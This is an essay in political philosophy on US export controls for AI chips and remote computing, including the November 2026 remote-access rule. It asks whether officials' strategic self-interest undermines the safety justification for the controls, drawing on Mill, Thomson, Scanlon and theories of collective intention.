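# Whether strategic self-interest undermines safety justifications for unilateral AI controls

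## The controls in question and what their makers say they are for

A unilateral AI control is a restriction that one state places on others' access to artificial intelligence (AI) chips, computing power or models without their agreement. Since October 2022, the United States has built the most extensive set of such controls, most of them directed at China. Defenders often justify these controls on safety grounds, arguing that they lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, such as a mass-casualty attack or a loss of human control over AI systems. But a state that keeps the best chips from its rivals also stands to gain commercially, militarily and diplomatically. Whether this self-interest undermines the safety justification is a question for moral and political philosophy, but answering it requires knowing what the controls do and what officials have said they are for.

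### Chips, rented computing and licences

To train a modern AI model, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Unlike algorithms and data, which cross borders as files, chips have to be made and shipped. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this makes computing power unusually practical to control, because large clusters of chips are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply them, and regulators can count them. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates nearly all of those, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. American technology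 is used at so many stages that the US government claims jurisdiction even over some chips that never enter the United States.

A company can also use chips that it does not own. The law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that remote access generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving any hardware or software. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of advanced AI chips as Washington tightened its controls on sales to China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in these nearby countries.

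The American rules are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces. An export licence rule makes a transaction unlawful unless the Bureau approves it, so its effect depends heavily on how the Bureau intends to treat applications. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out the policy for chips as it stood in November 2026. For most sales to China and the other countries under an American arms embargo, the Bureau presumes that it will refuse. For certain lower-performance chips bound for China, it decides case by case, and since January 2026 these have included Nvidia's H200. For a further set of countries, it presumes that it will approve. The embargoed countries make up "Country Group D:5", and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)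 lists two dozen of them, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

A licence requirement can depend on the destination, the buyer or the use, and it can still apply after the first sale. A Malaysian company may need the US government's permission to resell an American chip to a buyer in a neighbouring country, or even to start using it for a different customer.

### Three American rules

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed controls on advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. Its press release listed weapons of mass destruction among the military systems that such chips help China to produce. When the Bureau revised the controls a year later, it restated that their purpose was to protect American national security by restricting China's military modernisation and "degrading its ability to violate human rights" (Bureau of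 Industry and Security, 2023). Its later announcements give similar reasons, and in one the Bureau describes the targets as chips "critical for military advantage".

The second measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, had a much wider reach. Usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it appeared in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers, with close allies nearly unrestricted, embargoed states shut out and limits on how much computing power everyone else could import. It also added a control on the weights of the most advanced "closed" models, those whose developers do not publish the weights. The Bureau gave the standard reason, that the controls were necessary to protect "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".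 *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the aim more informatively, as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to those who would accept certain safety and security conditions. Of the three measures, this one's structure looks most like a safety regime, because a foreign buyer could earn access by taking precautions.

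The AI Diffusion Rule was never put into practice. Most of its requirements were to begin on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them, after protests from industry and American allies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The formal repeal came eighteen months later, in a new rule on rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) went on public display on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "AI", because an executive order had changed the official vocabulary. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies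 that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the Bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. It is roughly the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip of the 2022 generation, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the covered chips in a group. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that the group can span several data centres if their operators run them as one pool. An aggregate TPP of 12 million is therefore equivalent to about 750 H100s, which agrees with a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to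 US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

That is not much computing power by industry standards. WilmerHale call the threshold "notably low" and note that the Diffusion Rule would have let exporters ship more than twice as much without a licence as a low-volume order. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a realistic rate, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform that many. A Chinese customer just under the threshold could run an existing model for a good many users, but it could not train a very large one in a useful time unless it rented computing power at many unconnected sites at once. That possibility is one reason a regulator might set the threshold so low.

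The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end customer is, because the Bureau sees a high risk there of diversion, the resale or transfer of chips to buyers who are not allowed to have them. Companies with headquarters or a parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports each month. An American cloud company building in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence, while its Malaysian competitor needs one. One can defend the exemption on grounds of trust, since Washington can supervise American companies more easily, but it also gives them a commercial advantage. WilmerHale notes that the rule on remote access has no such exemption for data centres run by American operators.

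Another exemption, by contrast, supports the security rationale. It lets Chinese companies go on renting above the threshold for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or posts for shoppers and social-media users, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat", and a government that simply wanted to hurt Chinese internet companies would have had little reason to exempt them.

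### Sorting the stated reasons

Officials give several reasons for these rules, and the reasons are easy to conflate. The most constant is military advantage. It is the declared purpose of the 2022 rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security again puts it first in 2026, saying that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that support military and intelligence activities against the United States. The Bureau's examples are more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms, and disinformation.

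That list includes weapons proliferation, which in arms control usually means the spread of weapons to states or groups that lack them. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so a control aimed mainly at China has more to do with the quality of a rival's arsenal than with the number of arsenals. The usual meaning fits some other countries in the D:5 group better.

Economic leadership is harder to classify, because officials treat it as part of security. In a fact sheet on the Biden administration's record, the Bureau of Industry and Security pairs "offense", meaning investment in American technology and manufacturing, with "defense", meaning the denial of military technology to adversaries. In that scheme the controls are a form of defence, and other policies pursue leadership. Later documents link the controls to leadership too. The January 2026 rule that opened the path for the H200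 cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority", in the Bureau's words. The announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), calls the United States the global leader in the field and commits it to promoting American technology abroad for legitimate commercial purposes. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would have Congress declare that protecting the country's semiconductor advantage is "essential to national security". In *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the law firm Jones Day interprets the November rule as part of a continuing effort to maintain technological advantage.

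The official text gives the safety justification some support by mentioning weapons of mass destruction, since an AI-assisted biological or nuclear attack is a catastrophe by anyone's definition. But the Bureau presents such an attack as something a hostile state might do to the United States. Its examples don't include loss of human control over AI, which is a different kind of danger because a system that escapes its operators threatens everybody, whether those operators are in China or the United States.

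The argument that chip controls make AI safer comes from advocates and should not be attributed to the rules themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, makes it clearly in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He supports chip controls primarily to keep democracies ahead of autocracies, but he adds that a comfortable lead could give the United States time, which it would not have in a close race, to learn how to inspect what happens inside AI models before the most powerful ones arrive. This is a serious argument, but a lead improves safety only if the leader slows down and uses the time, and an export licence binds the chip seller without requiring American developers to be more careful. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back. This doesn't refute Amodei's argument, but it means the public is hearing it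 from people with a stake in the outcome.

### As large a lead as possible

Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech on technology policy in Washington that critics of the controls have quoted ever since. He said the United States had long aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies, and that this was no longer enough. He said it must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

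Sullivan was speaking as a security official, and he thought the lead mattered because computing underlies so much else, including military power. On that reading, he wanted the lead for the sake of security, so his statement isn't necessarily an admission that the security rationale was a cover.

Still, the two rationales support different policies. If the purpose is to stop a specified military use, the control is sufficient once it does that, and it need not cover civilian uses that pose no threat. The exemption for recommender systems follows this logic. But if the purpose is the largest possible lead, no control is ever sufficient, because any progress by the rival counts as a loss, including progress in medicine or in making AI safer. Morrison Foerster's lawyers, reviewing the whole series of rules, describe an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for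 frontier models with "military and civilian purposes". This is a law firm's interpretation, not an official statement, but it is closer to Sullivan's speech than to the Bureau's account of the 2022 rule.

### Three questions

Critics who say the controls are "really about" American dominance may be making any of three charges, and answering one may not answer the others.

They may mean that the control is wrong. The question is then whether it is permissible for the United States to withhold these chips, given what doing so is likely to prevent and how it burdens the people who go without them. Some philosophers think that an agent's reasons have no bearing on whether an act is permissible. Others think that an otherwise acceptable act can be wrong because of what the agent is trying to achieve.

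Or they may mean that the United States lacks legitimacy, the moral right to make and enforce the rule, even if the rule is a good one. The November rule raises this question because it puts duties on the owner of a data centre in Malaysia who had no part in importing the chips and has no vote in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a worse standing in the American export system. There are doubts about the Bureau's authority under American law too. WilmerHale point out that the Bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and that it had urged Congress to pass a bill on remote access which has not become law. A gap in domestic legal authority does not settle whether a rule is legitimate towards foreigners, but it weakens the case that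 it is.

The remaining charge concerns how far others should believe a government that says AI in the wrong hands could kill a great many people, when that government profits if they accept this. The self-interest is evidence about the speaker, and the danger may be real even if the speaker exaggerates it or cares about something else. The evidence is also messy, because a government is many people. The Bureau announced the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale see in that wording a split between agencies over whether to issue the rule at all. An official in Jakarta or Beijing who wants to know the real reason for the rule may find that those who wrote it, those who signed it and those who resisted it would each give a different one.

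## Motive, intention, justification and pretext

A critic of chip controls needs to distinguish several things that the word "reason" covers. An agent's intention is what the agent sets out to bring about, including the means chosen. A motive is the consideration that moves the agent to form that intention. A justification is a consideration that actually favours the act strongly enough to warrant it, whether or not anyone acted on it. A pretext is a stated reason that did not move the agent, offered to hide the one that did.

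Two people can share an intention but differ in motive. In *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, the philosopher Anton Markoč (2016) imagines two doctors who each give a lethal drug to a terminally ill patient at the patient's request, one out of concern for a dignified death and the other out of hatred. Some motives can't be intentions. Markoč notes that fine weather can move someone to go for a run, but the runner can't intend the weather. Similarly, China's existing nuclear arsenal may move an American official to restrict chips, but the official doesn't intend China to have that arsenal.

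### Mill on the tyrant and the drowning man

In *Utilitarianism*, his defence of the view that acts are right in so far as they promote happiness, John Stuart Mill made a well-known attempt to distinguish motive from intention. He had written that someone who saves a fellow creature from drowning does right, whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. A clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, objected by imagining a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls the man out to torture him. Davies thought nobody would call that rescue morally right, so the motive must matter.

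Mill replied in a footnote that Davies had confused motive with intention. He argued that the tyrant and the benevolent rescuer differ in more than motive. In the tyrant's case "the act itself is different", because the rescue is the first step of something far worse than leaving the man to drown. For Mill, the morality of an action depends entirely on the intention, or "what the agent wills to do". The motive is the feeling that makes him will it. It affects the morality of an act only if it changes the act, though it matters a great deal to our opinion of the agent.

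This reply depends on where the act ends. Mill counts the torture as part of the act because the tyrant already plans it when he dives in. If the act ends at the beach, one could say that the tyrant intends a rescue and that the torture is his motive. The legal philosopher Fernando Tesón comes close to this view in the Carnegie Council's *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* (2005), where he describes a motive as a further goal that one wants to achieve with the act. On the definitions above, the plan to torture is part of the intention, and the hatred behind it is the motive.

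If a government withholds chips as the first step in a plan to force a rival to give up territory, it is like the tyrant, and Mill could condemn the control as part of the larger act. If the government withholds chips to prevent an AI-assisted attack, but the president's motive is re-election, he is like the rescuer who hopes for a reward. Mill would think less of the president for that motive but would not judge the control any more harshly.

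Strategic self-interest can be part of an official's intention as well as the motive. Dario Amodei has argued for chip controls partly on the ground that a lead would give the United States time to make AI safe, which treats the lead as a means. An official who accepted this argument would intend to get ahead of China, because an intention includes the means, but would want the lead for the sake of safety. So evidence that Washington set out to gain an advantage, such as Jake Sullivan's speech, doesn't by itself show that safety was not the motive. The official's response to a verified agreement that gave everyone the same time without giving anyone a lead would help show what the motive was. An official who wanted the lead only as a means to safety would have no reason to reject the agreement.

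### From expected benefit to motive, and from motive to pretext

Any government that restricts a rival's access to chips can foresee that its own companies may gain, but foreseeing this is different from being motivated by it. Markoč describes mere foresight as "motivationally inert".

Philosophers often test whether an agent aimed at an effect by imagining that the effect failed to occur. They ask whether the agent's plan would then have failed, and whether the agent would look for another way to bring the effect about or at least be disappointed. Suppose the November rule kept computing power from Chinese weapons laboratories but Chinese internet companies prospered anyway. Officials would start drafting another rule if they had aimed at a commercial gain, but not if they had merely expected one.

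Disappointment doesn't settle the matter, though. Markoč discusses a case of Frances Kamm's in which a host wants to give a party so that she and her friends can have fun. She knows it will leave a mess, and she wouldn't give it unless she expected her friends to feel indebted and help her clean up. She gives the party because they will help, but not in order to make them help, and she will still be disappointed if they go home early. A president might be in a similar position. He wants a control for safety's sake, but chipmakers will lose sales, and he can risk angering them only because other American companies will gain. The gain is a condition of his acting, and to that extent it moves him, but he doesn't impose the control to bring it about.

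A stated reason is a pretext only if it played no part in the decision and the speaker offers it as cover. A self-interested motive therefore doesn't by itself make a pretext. Someone who saves a drowning child purely for the fame, and tells the newspapers so, deceives nobody. Similarly, the Bureau of Industry and Security openly stated an interest when it cited American "technological superiority" in its January 2026 rule. A critic may dislike that interest but can't say that the Bureau hid it in that rule. A false reason is not a pretext if the speaker believed it and acted on it, but a true reason can be one. Suppose AI really could help a hostile state build a biological weapon, and the makers of a control cared only about market share but mentioned the weapon to look respectable. Their stated reason would be a pretext, yet the danger may still justify the control.

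### Four structures of mixed motive

Governments usually have more than one motive, so it helps to ask what each would have led them to do by itself. The November rule requires a licence for large amounts of rented computing. The safety reason is that a hostile state could use rented chips to develop weapons of mass destruction. The self-interested reason is that Chinese AI developers would fall further behind American ones. The public record doesn't show which reason would have been enough by itself, so the following cases are hypothetical, and in each one officials publish only the safety reason.

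| Would safety alone have produced the rule? | Would advantage alone have produced it? | What officials would have done | Is the safety reason a pretext? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Imposed the rule even if American companies gained nothing | No |
| No | Yes | Imposed the rule even if rented chips were useless for weapons work | Yes, if it moved nobody and officials offer it to hide the commercial aim |
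| Yes | Yes | Imposed the rule for either reason | No, as long as the danger did in fact move them |
| No | No | Imposed the rule only because the danger and the lead together outweighed the lost sales | No, but the published account is incomplete |

If strategic advantage alone was enough to motivate a control and safety alone was not, one still has to check whether safety influenced the decision at all. An official may care a little about a safety risk such as weapons, but too little to act on that concern alone, and then exaggerate how much he cares. Exaggerating the concern is a kind of dishonesty, but he did not invent it.

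If either the danger or the expected gain was reason enough for the rule, a critic can truthfully say that Washington would have imposed it even without the danger. But Washington would also have imposed it with nothing to gain. What officials would have done is good evidence of their motives, but it doesn't prove them. Officials may have decided for commercial reasons and never considered the danger, though it would have moved them if they had. If they then cited the danger to hide those commercial reasons, safety was a pretext.

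A single counterfactual may not identify the case either. In a debate with Tesón at the Carnegie Council, Kenneth Roth, then the head of Human Rights Watch, asked the audience to imagine that Iraqi generals had overthrown Saddam Hussein on the eve of the 2003 invasion, let in the weapons inspectors and remained just as repressive. He was sure that the United States would not have invaded. If Roth is right, concern for Iraqis was not enough to cause the war, but it might still have been necessary alongside the security reasons. To rule that out, one would have to ask whether the United States would have invaded Iraq if its government had been mild but suspected of having the same weapons.

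### The shape test

A motive that played no part in the decision to impose a control can still shape its terms. Suppose Washington decided to control rented computing for safety reasons alone. Officials would still have to choose the threshold, the list of countries, the exemptions and any expiry date, and they might have American sales in mind when they did. A second test is therefore whether the control would have had the same scope, exemptions and duration if safety had been the only motive.

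Roth applied similar reasoning to Iraq. He thought a dominant humanitarian purpose mattered because it affects the daily decisions that determine how many civilians come to harm. A government intent on protecting Iraqis, he argued, would have listened to General Shinseki, who said several hundred thousand troops would be needed to avoid chaos after the invasion. For Roth, the smaller force was both evidence that the war's main purpose was not humanitarian and one of the ways the lack of such a purpose hurt people.

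The November rule's exemption for recommender systems seems to pass the shape test. The exemption for American companies that build data centres in Malaysia is harder to interpret. If the reason for it is that American companies are easier to supervise, a Malaysian company that accepted equally close supervision should be exempt too. To the extent that the need for a licence depends on nationality rather than supervision, commercial advantage is the better explanation. Safety could then be the true reason for the rule but a pretext for the exemption.

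How long a control lasts can also indicate its purpose. If it served only to keep chips out of weapons work, it could lapse for any buyer once inspectors could verify that the buyer was not using the chips for that work, whereas a control intended to preserve a lead would have to tighten as the buyer caught up.

Testing a control against its stated safety purpose requires a baseline, however, and people who care about safety disagree about what it should be. Someone worried about biological weapons might want narrow controls. Someone who believes that a lead over China gives more time for safety research would want to slow all of China's leading developers, including civilian ones, and the resulting rule could look just like one designed for commercial advantage. A rule may also fail to match its stated purpose because drafters make mistakes, placate allies and prefer rules that are easy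 to apply. A mismatch is therefore only evidence of pretext, and courts have to weigh it with the rest of the record.

### Whether a state has motives

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that even a legislature is a "they", not an "it", and that treating it as having one mind is a mistake. Speaking of Washington that way is convenient but open to the same objection. Ryan Doerfler's *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (2017) distinguishes two strands of this scepticism.

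One strand concerns what a majority wants. Suppose Congress has three equal factions and is choosing among no chip control, a narrow control on weapons work and a broad control on all advanced computing. Members who fear AI weapons like the narrow control best and the broad one second. Members who want American dominance like the broad control best and the narrow one least, because the narrow one costs sales and gains them little. Members who speak for exporters like no control best and the narrow one second. One majority then prefers the narrow control to the broad one, another prefers the broad one to none, and a third prefers none to the narrow one.

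Whoever sets the order of the votes can get any of the three results. If Congress first votes between the two controls and then between the winner and no control, it ends up with no control. If it first votes between the broad control and no control, it ends up with the narrow control. The outcome may depend as much on the order of the votes as on anything one could call the will of Congress.

The other strand bears more directly on motive. Legislators who agree on a policy can each have a different reason for supporting it. In Doerfler's illustration, one legislator thinks the policy will be effective, while another thinks it will be less effective but an adequate fig leaf. John Manning, in *Inside Congress's Mind* (2015), finds doubts of this kind across rival schools of legal interpretation. Brian Flanagan, in *Collective Mental Action* (2025), describes the dominant view among legal philosophers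 and political scientists as sceptical that legislatures are collective agents.

Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) sharpens the difficulty with an example. Three judges must decide whether to grant a retrial, which the law requires if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. One judge thinks only that the evidence was inadmissible, another thinks only that the confession was forced, and the third finds nothing wrong. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it.

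A group can act from mixed motives even when none of its members has them. For example, three officials might vote on a chip control. One supports it for safety and sees no strategic advantage in it, one supports it for advantage and thinks the danger is science fiction, and one opposes it. The control passes two to one, although neither reason has majority support, and it would fail if either reason were removed.

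Defenders of collective intention reply that a group's intention need not be the sum of its members' intentions. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group agency* (2011) that companies, churches and states can be genuine agents over and above their members. Such accounts often rely on a functionalist theory of mind. Stephanie Collins and David Tan explain in *Legislative Intent and Agency* (2024) that, on this theory, an intention is a state that plays the right part among an agent's other attitudes and dispositions to act, so having one doesn't require a brain. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit adds the organisational conditions that members act flexibly as their shared goals require and accept the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or of a voice they construct.

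A court could act more like a single reasoner if the judges voted on each ground and let those votes determine the outcome. They would then reject both grounds and refuse the retrial. A government that worked this way would sometimes drop a control that most of its officials wanted. Lars Moen (2023) argues on grounds of parsimony that if the attitudes of individuals explain what a group does, there is no good reason to credit the group with a mind as well. The November rule seems to support Moen's view. If WilmerHale are right that its announcement reveals a split between agencies, we learn more by finding out which agency won than by asking what the United States was thinking.

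Richard Ekins's *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012) defends the idea that legislatures have intentions. As Jeffrey Brand explains in his review, Ekins thinks the sceptics refute only the idea that legislative intent is an aggregate of individual legislators' intentions. On his view, all legislators, including those who vote no, share a standing intention that a bill should become law if it gets enough votes. When it does, the legislature intends the plan set out in the bill, which was open to everyone before the vote. Brand worries that this plan tends to become whatever a wise and well-informed legislator would have meant, in which case legislative intent adds nothing to good legal reasoning.

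Ekins's theory oddly implies that a legislature could hardly have a hidden motive, however many of its members did, which makes it hard to charge the legislature with pretext. A senator who votes no shares the intention to enact the bill but need not share anybody's reason for enacting it, and a reason that some senators keep to themselves is not part of the open plan. Doerfler's proposal has much the same result. He thinks that Congress has few if any intentions beyond enacting a text, and that readers should pretend the statute was written by a single author, who would not have the members' private motives, such as pleasing campaign donors.

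Doerfler denies that sharing an intention means adding up attitudes, so he doesn't rest this on Shepsle's argument. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its people have never heard of, if they have left legal strategy to its general counsel. Congress has no comparable arrangement. An executive department has something closer to one, and since the Bureau writes the chip rules, those rules can be attributed to an author more plausibly than most statutes can. But with this kind of delegation, an organization takes on its delegate's intentions more readily than her motives. If the counsel settles to hide her own mistake, the company has intended to settle, but it would be strange to say that the company settled to hide her mistake. Similarly, an export official's private hope of a job at an AI company would not become a motive of the United States.

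Collins and Tan's account suggests a way to tell which motives belong to the state. They tie the intention behind a statute to everything else the legislature has committed itself to over time. If we extend this to motives, safety is the state's reason for a control only if it fits with the rest of what the state does, such as how it treats dangerous AI work by its own companies.

One can also stop attributing a mind to the group and speak only of the purposes that its policy process served. A purpose counts here only if it helped produce the rule, since one that the rule merely happens to serve is an expected benefit. One therefore asks whether the process would have produced the control, in the same form, without the people who wanted it for safety or without those who wanted it for advantage. Victoria Nourse recommends a similar approach to statutes in *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*,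 where she looks for the meaning of a group's decision in evidence about its context and "not imagined minds". The four structures and the shape test still apply, as the three officials show. Pretext becomes a charge against particular people, who may have deceived their colleagues as well as the public.

A government's published reasons for a policy matter even if its officials privately had other motives. The legal scholar Bernard Bell argues that a legislature's explanations of a statute deserve legal recognition because the legislature stated them publicly, regardless of what they reveal about anyone's desires. By the same reasoning, if a government defended a chip control on safety grounds, others could hold it to those grounds when it decides whom to exempt.

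Mill thought motives matter especially when they indicate a habitual disposition likely to produce useful or hurtful actions. A policy process has no feelings, so it can't have motives in Mill's sense, but a bureaucracy can have such a disposition. If American AI companies can reliably shape export rules in their own favour, Beijing has good reason to expect more such rules, whoever drafted the last one and whatever they had in mind.

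## The case that only the justifiability of the rule counts

Suppose the critics are right that the officials who wrote the chip controls cared only about American market share. Many philosophers would say that this leaves it open whether the controls are permissible. Their argument is short:

1. To say whether an act is permissible is to answer the question of whether an agent may do it.
2. The answer depends on the considerations for and against the act, such as whom it would harm, whom it would protect and what the agent has promised.
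3. The agent's motive is not one of those considerations.
4. So if those considerations justify an act, a bad motive cannot make it impermissible.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. Most of the dispute is about whether motive belongs among the considerations. The philosophers involved usually write about intention, but they tend to use the word for whatever the agent took to count in favour of the act, which includes motive. Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, rejects the argument but concedes that four decades of such arguments have probably put his side in the minority.

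### The pilot who looks inward

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, imagines a pilot whose country is at war with a villainous enemy. His superiors have ordered him to bomb a place that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and he asks whether he may. Suppose someone answers that he may if he would be aiming at the factory and merely foreseeing the children's deaths, but not if he would be aiming at the children to terrorise the population. The same bombs would fall on the same buildings either way. Thomson calls this answer a "queer performance" and doubts that anyone thinks the pilot should decide by "looking inward" for his intention.

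She was arguing against the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as harder to justify than merely foreseen harm. But the case works at least as well for an official who asks an adviser whether she may sign a chip control. The official expects to discuss how likely an attack is, how much the control would reduce the chance, and how much it would harm a hospital in Jakarta that wants to run a diagnostic model. It would be strange for the adviser to say that she may sign if she is thinking of pandemics but not if she is thinking of campaign donors.

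Thomson's other example is Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is obviously permissible for him to give it to her, since she needs it to live. It makes no difference whether he wants her estate or wants her to get into heaven early. In Thomson's view, people who disagree confuse fault with permissibility. Someone can act wrongly without being at fault, and Alfred would be gravely at fault even though his act is permissible.

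### What a principle is for

T. M. Scanlon reached a similar conclusion in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, but he explained the mistake differently. He thinks a moral principle has a deliberative use, which is to guide an agent's decision by identifying what counts for and against an act, and a critical use, which is to judge how the agent decided.

Suppose a man breaks a promise to make money. A critic can rightly say that he was wrong to treat the money as a good enough reason. But if he had asked beforehand why he shouldn't break it, the answer would have been that he promised, not that he would be aiming at his own profit. Scanlon says the same of someone who could easily save a rival from death but would benefit from letting him die. Letting the rival die is wrong because he needs help, and the benefit doesn't weaken that reason.

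A critical judgment such as "Washington was wrong to cut off hospitals for the sake of market share" is easy to mistake for an explanation of why the act is wrong. The judgment may be true, but on Scanlon's view the act would be wrong because it harmed hospitals without an adequate justification. If a real reduction in risk is an adequate justification, cutting them off is permissible even if officials cared only about market share.

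Scanlon works out which considerations count by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject a given principle as a guide to conduct. This test is central to his moral theory, contractualism. A principle that let people break promises at will would fail it, because others need to be able to rely on promises. A principle that required people to keep promises no matter what would also fail, because it would constrain them too much. One refines the exceptions until nobody can reasonably object.

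Scanlon doesn't discuss export controls, but his method can be applied to them. People who depend on American chips could reasonably reject a principle that let Washington withhold them whenever it liked. The likely victims of an AI-assisted attack could reasonably reject a principle that required the consent of everyone restricted, because that would give the attacker a veto. A more plausible principle would permit a control if it substantially lowers a grave risk, no less burdensome measure would work as well, and the burdens are proportionate. Applying that principle takes a good deal of evidence, but it doesn't require evidence of what officials wanted.

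### A useful control with a selfish author

Suppose a control makes it much harder for a hostile group to design a pandemic virus with AI. Its main downside is that some foreign companies get better chatbots a year late. The officials responsible have read the evidence about the virus and don't care. They approve it because American companies will gain customers.

On Scanlon's view the control is permissible. The commercial gain to the officials can't justify a disproportionate burden on others, just as the bystander's advantage in losing a rival can't justify the rival's death. But the gain doesn't make a proportionate burden disproportionate either. Scanlon discusses Thomson's example of a doctor who dislikes her patient and gives him a lethal dose of painkiller that it would otherwise be permissible to give. Scanlon says the patient shouldn't have to wait until a doctor with better intentions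 comes on duty. Likewise, people at risk from an engineered virus shouldn't have to wait for an administration with better intentions.

A commercial motive may lead officials to write too broad a rule. If they also block chips for weather forecasting, which has nothing to do with the virus, that part of the control is impermissible because it burdens people for no safety benefit. A critic can show this by comparing burdens with benefits, without investigating the officials' motives.

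The case is harder to make if officials never looked at the safety evidence. Amir Saemi (2009), in *Intention and permissibility*, discusses a man who maliciously burns his neighbour's cornfield. Unknown to him, a forest fire is approaching, and the burnt field stops it from reaching a nearby town. Saemi thinks the man acted impermissibly and that views like Scanlon's can't explain why. But by Saemi's own account, Scanlon requires a good reason that is reasonably accessible to the agent. If the man had no way of knowing about the fire, the town's safety wasn't an accessible reason, and Scanlon can condemn him without mentioning malice. Similarly, an official who restricts chips with no evidence of danger can't claim a justification even if the danger later turns out to be real.

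The officials who read the evidence and didn't care differ from the man in the cornfield in that they knew their control would prevent attacks. An agent passes Saemi's test if he acted intentionally under some description that justifies the harm, and Saemi thinks people usually act intentionally when they bring about results they foresee. These officials would therefore seem to pass the test too, though they wanted only customers.

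### How motive comes back in

In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon still gives an agent's reasons a substantial role. Hallvard Lillehammer details that role in a critical review, *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (2010).

Intentions help predict what an agent will do. If someone breaks a promise in order to hurt a friend, the friend has reason to expect more harm, and on any view, likely harm counts against an act.

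Intentions also affect what Scanlon calls the meaning of an act, which is the significance, for the agent and others, of the agent's willingness to do it for the reasons he or she has. This meaning can affect whether the act is permissible when people rely on it. In Lillehammer's example, a man pretends to care about a wealthy relative's health to benefit from her will, and she is generous only because she believes him. Scanlon would say that he acts wrongly, but that the basic wrong is misleading her or taking advantage of her mistake.

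A government can do the same to an ally. Suppose Washington asks an ally to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and the ally accepts the loss only because it thinks the control is meant to prevent a catastrophe. If the real purpose is market share, Washington has exploited the ally's mistake, which is wrong even if the control does lower the risk. The ally's complaint is about how Washington obtained its help, so a Chinese company that never believed the stated reason can't make the same complaint, though it may have others. Whether officials owe sincere reasons to everyone they govern is a separate question about legitimacy.

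Blame is a response to the meaning of an act, so it can be appropriate even when the act was permissible. On Scanlon's account, to blame someone is to conclude that their reasons show attitudes that damage the relationship, and to change one's own attitude accordingly. Lillehammer gives the example of a friendship that turns into a strategic relationship of mutual convenience. An ally that discovers a commercial motive behind a useful control might keep enforcing it but stop trusting Washington as a partner. This wouldn't make the existing control impermissible, but it could weaken the case for the next one if that control would work only with the ally's help.

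In all of this, motive matters because of something else, such as a likely harm or a deception. Markoč calls this relevance derivative. He agrees with Thomson and Scanlon that a bad intention is never the fundamental reason an act is wrong.

### A lead that has to be used well

Something that matters only derivatively can still decide whether a control is permissible. For example, the lead that Amodei hopes for lowers the risk only if American developers use it to make AI safe.

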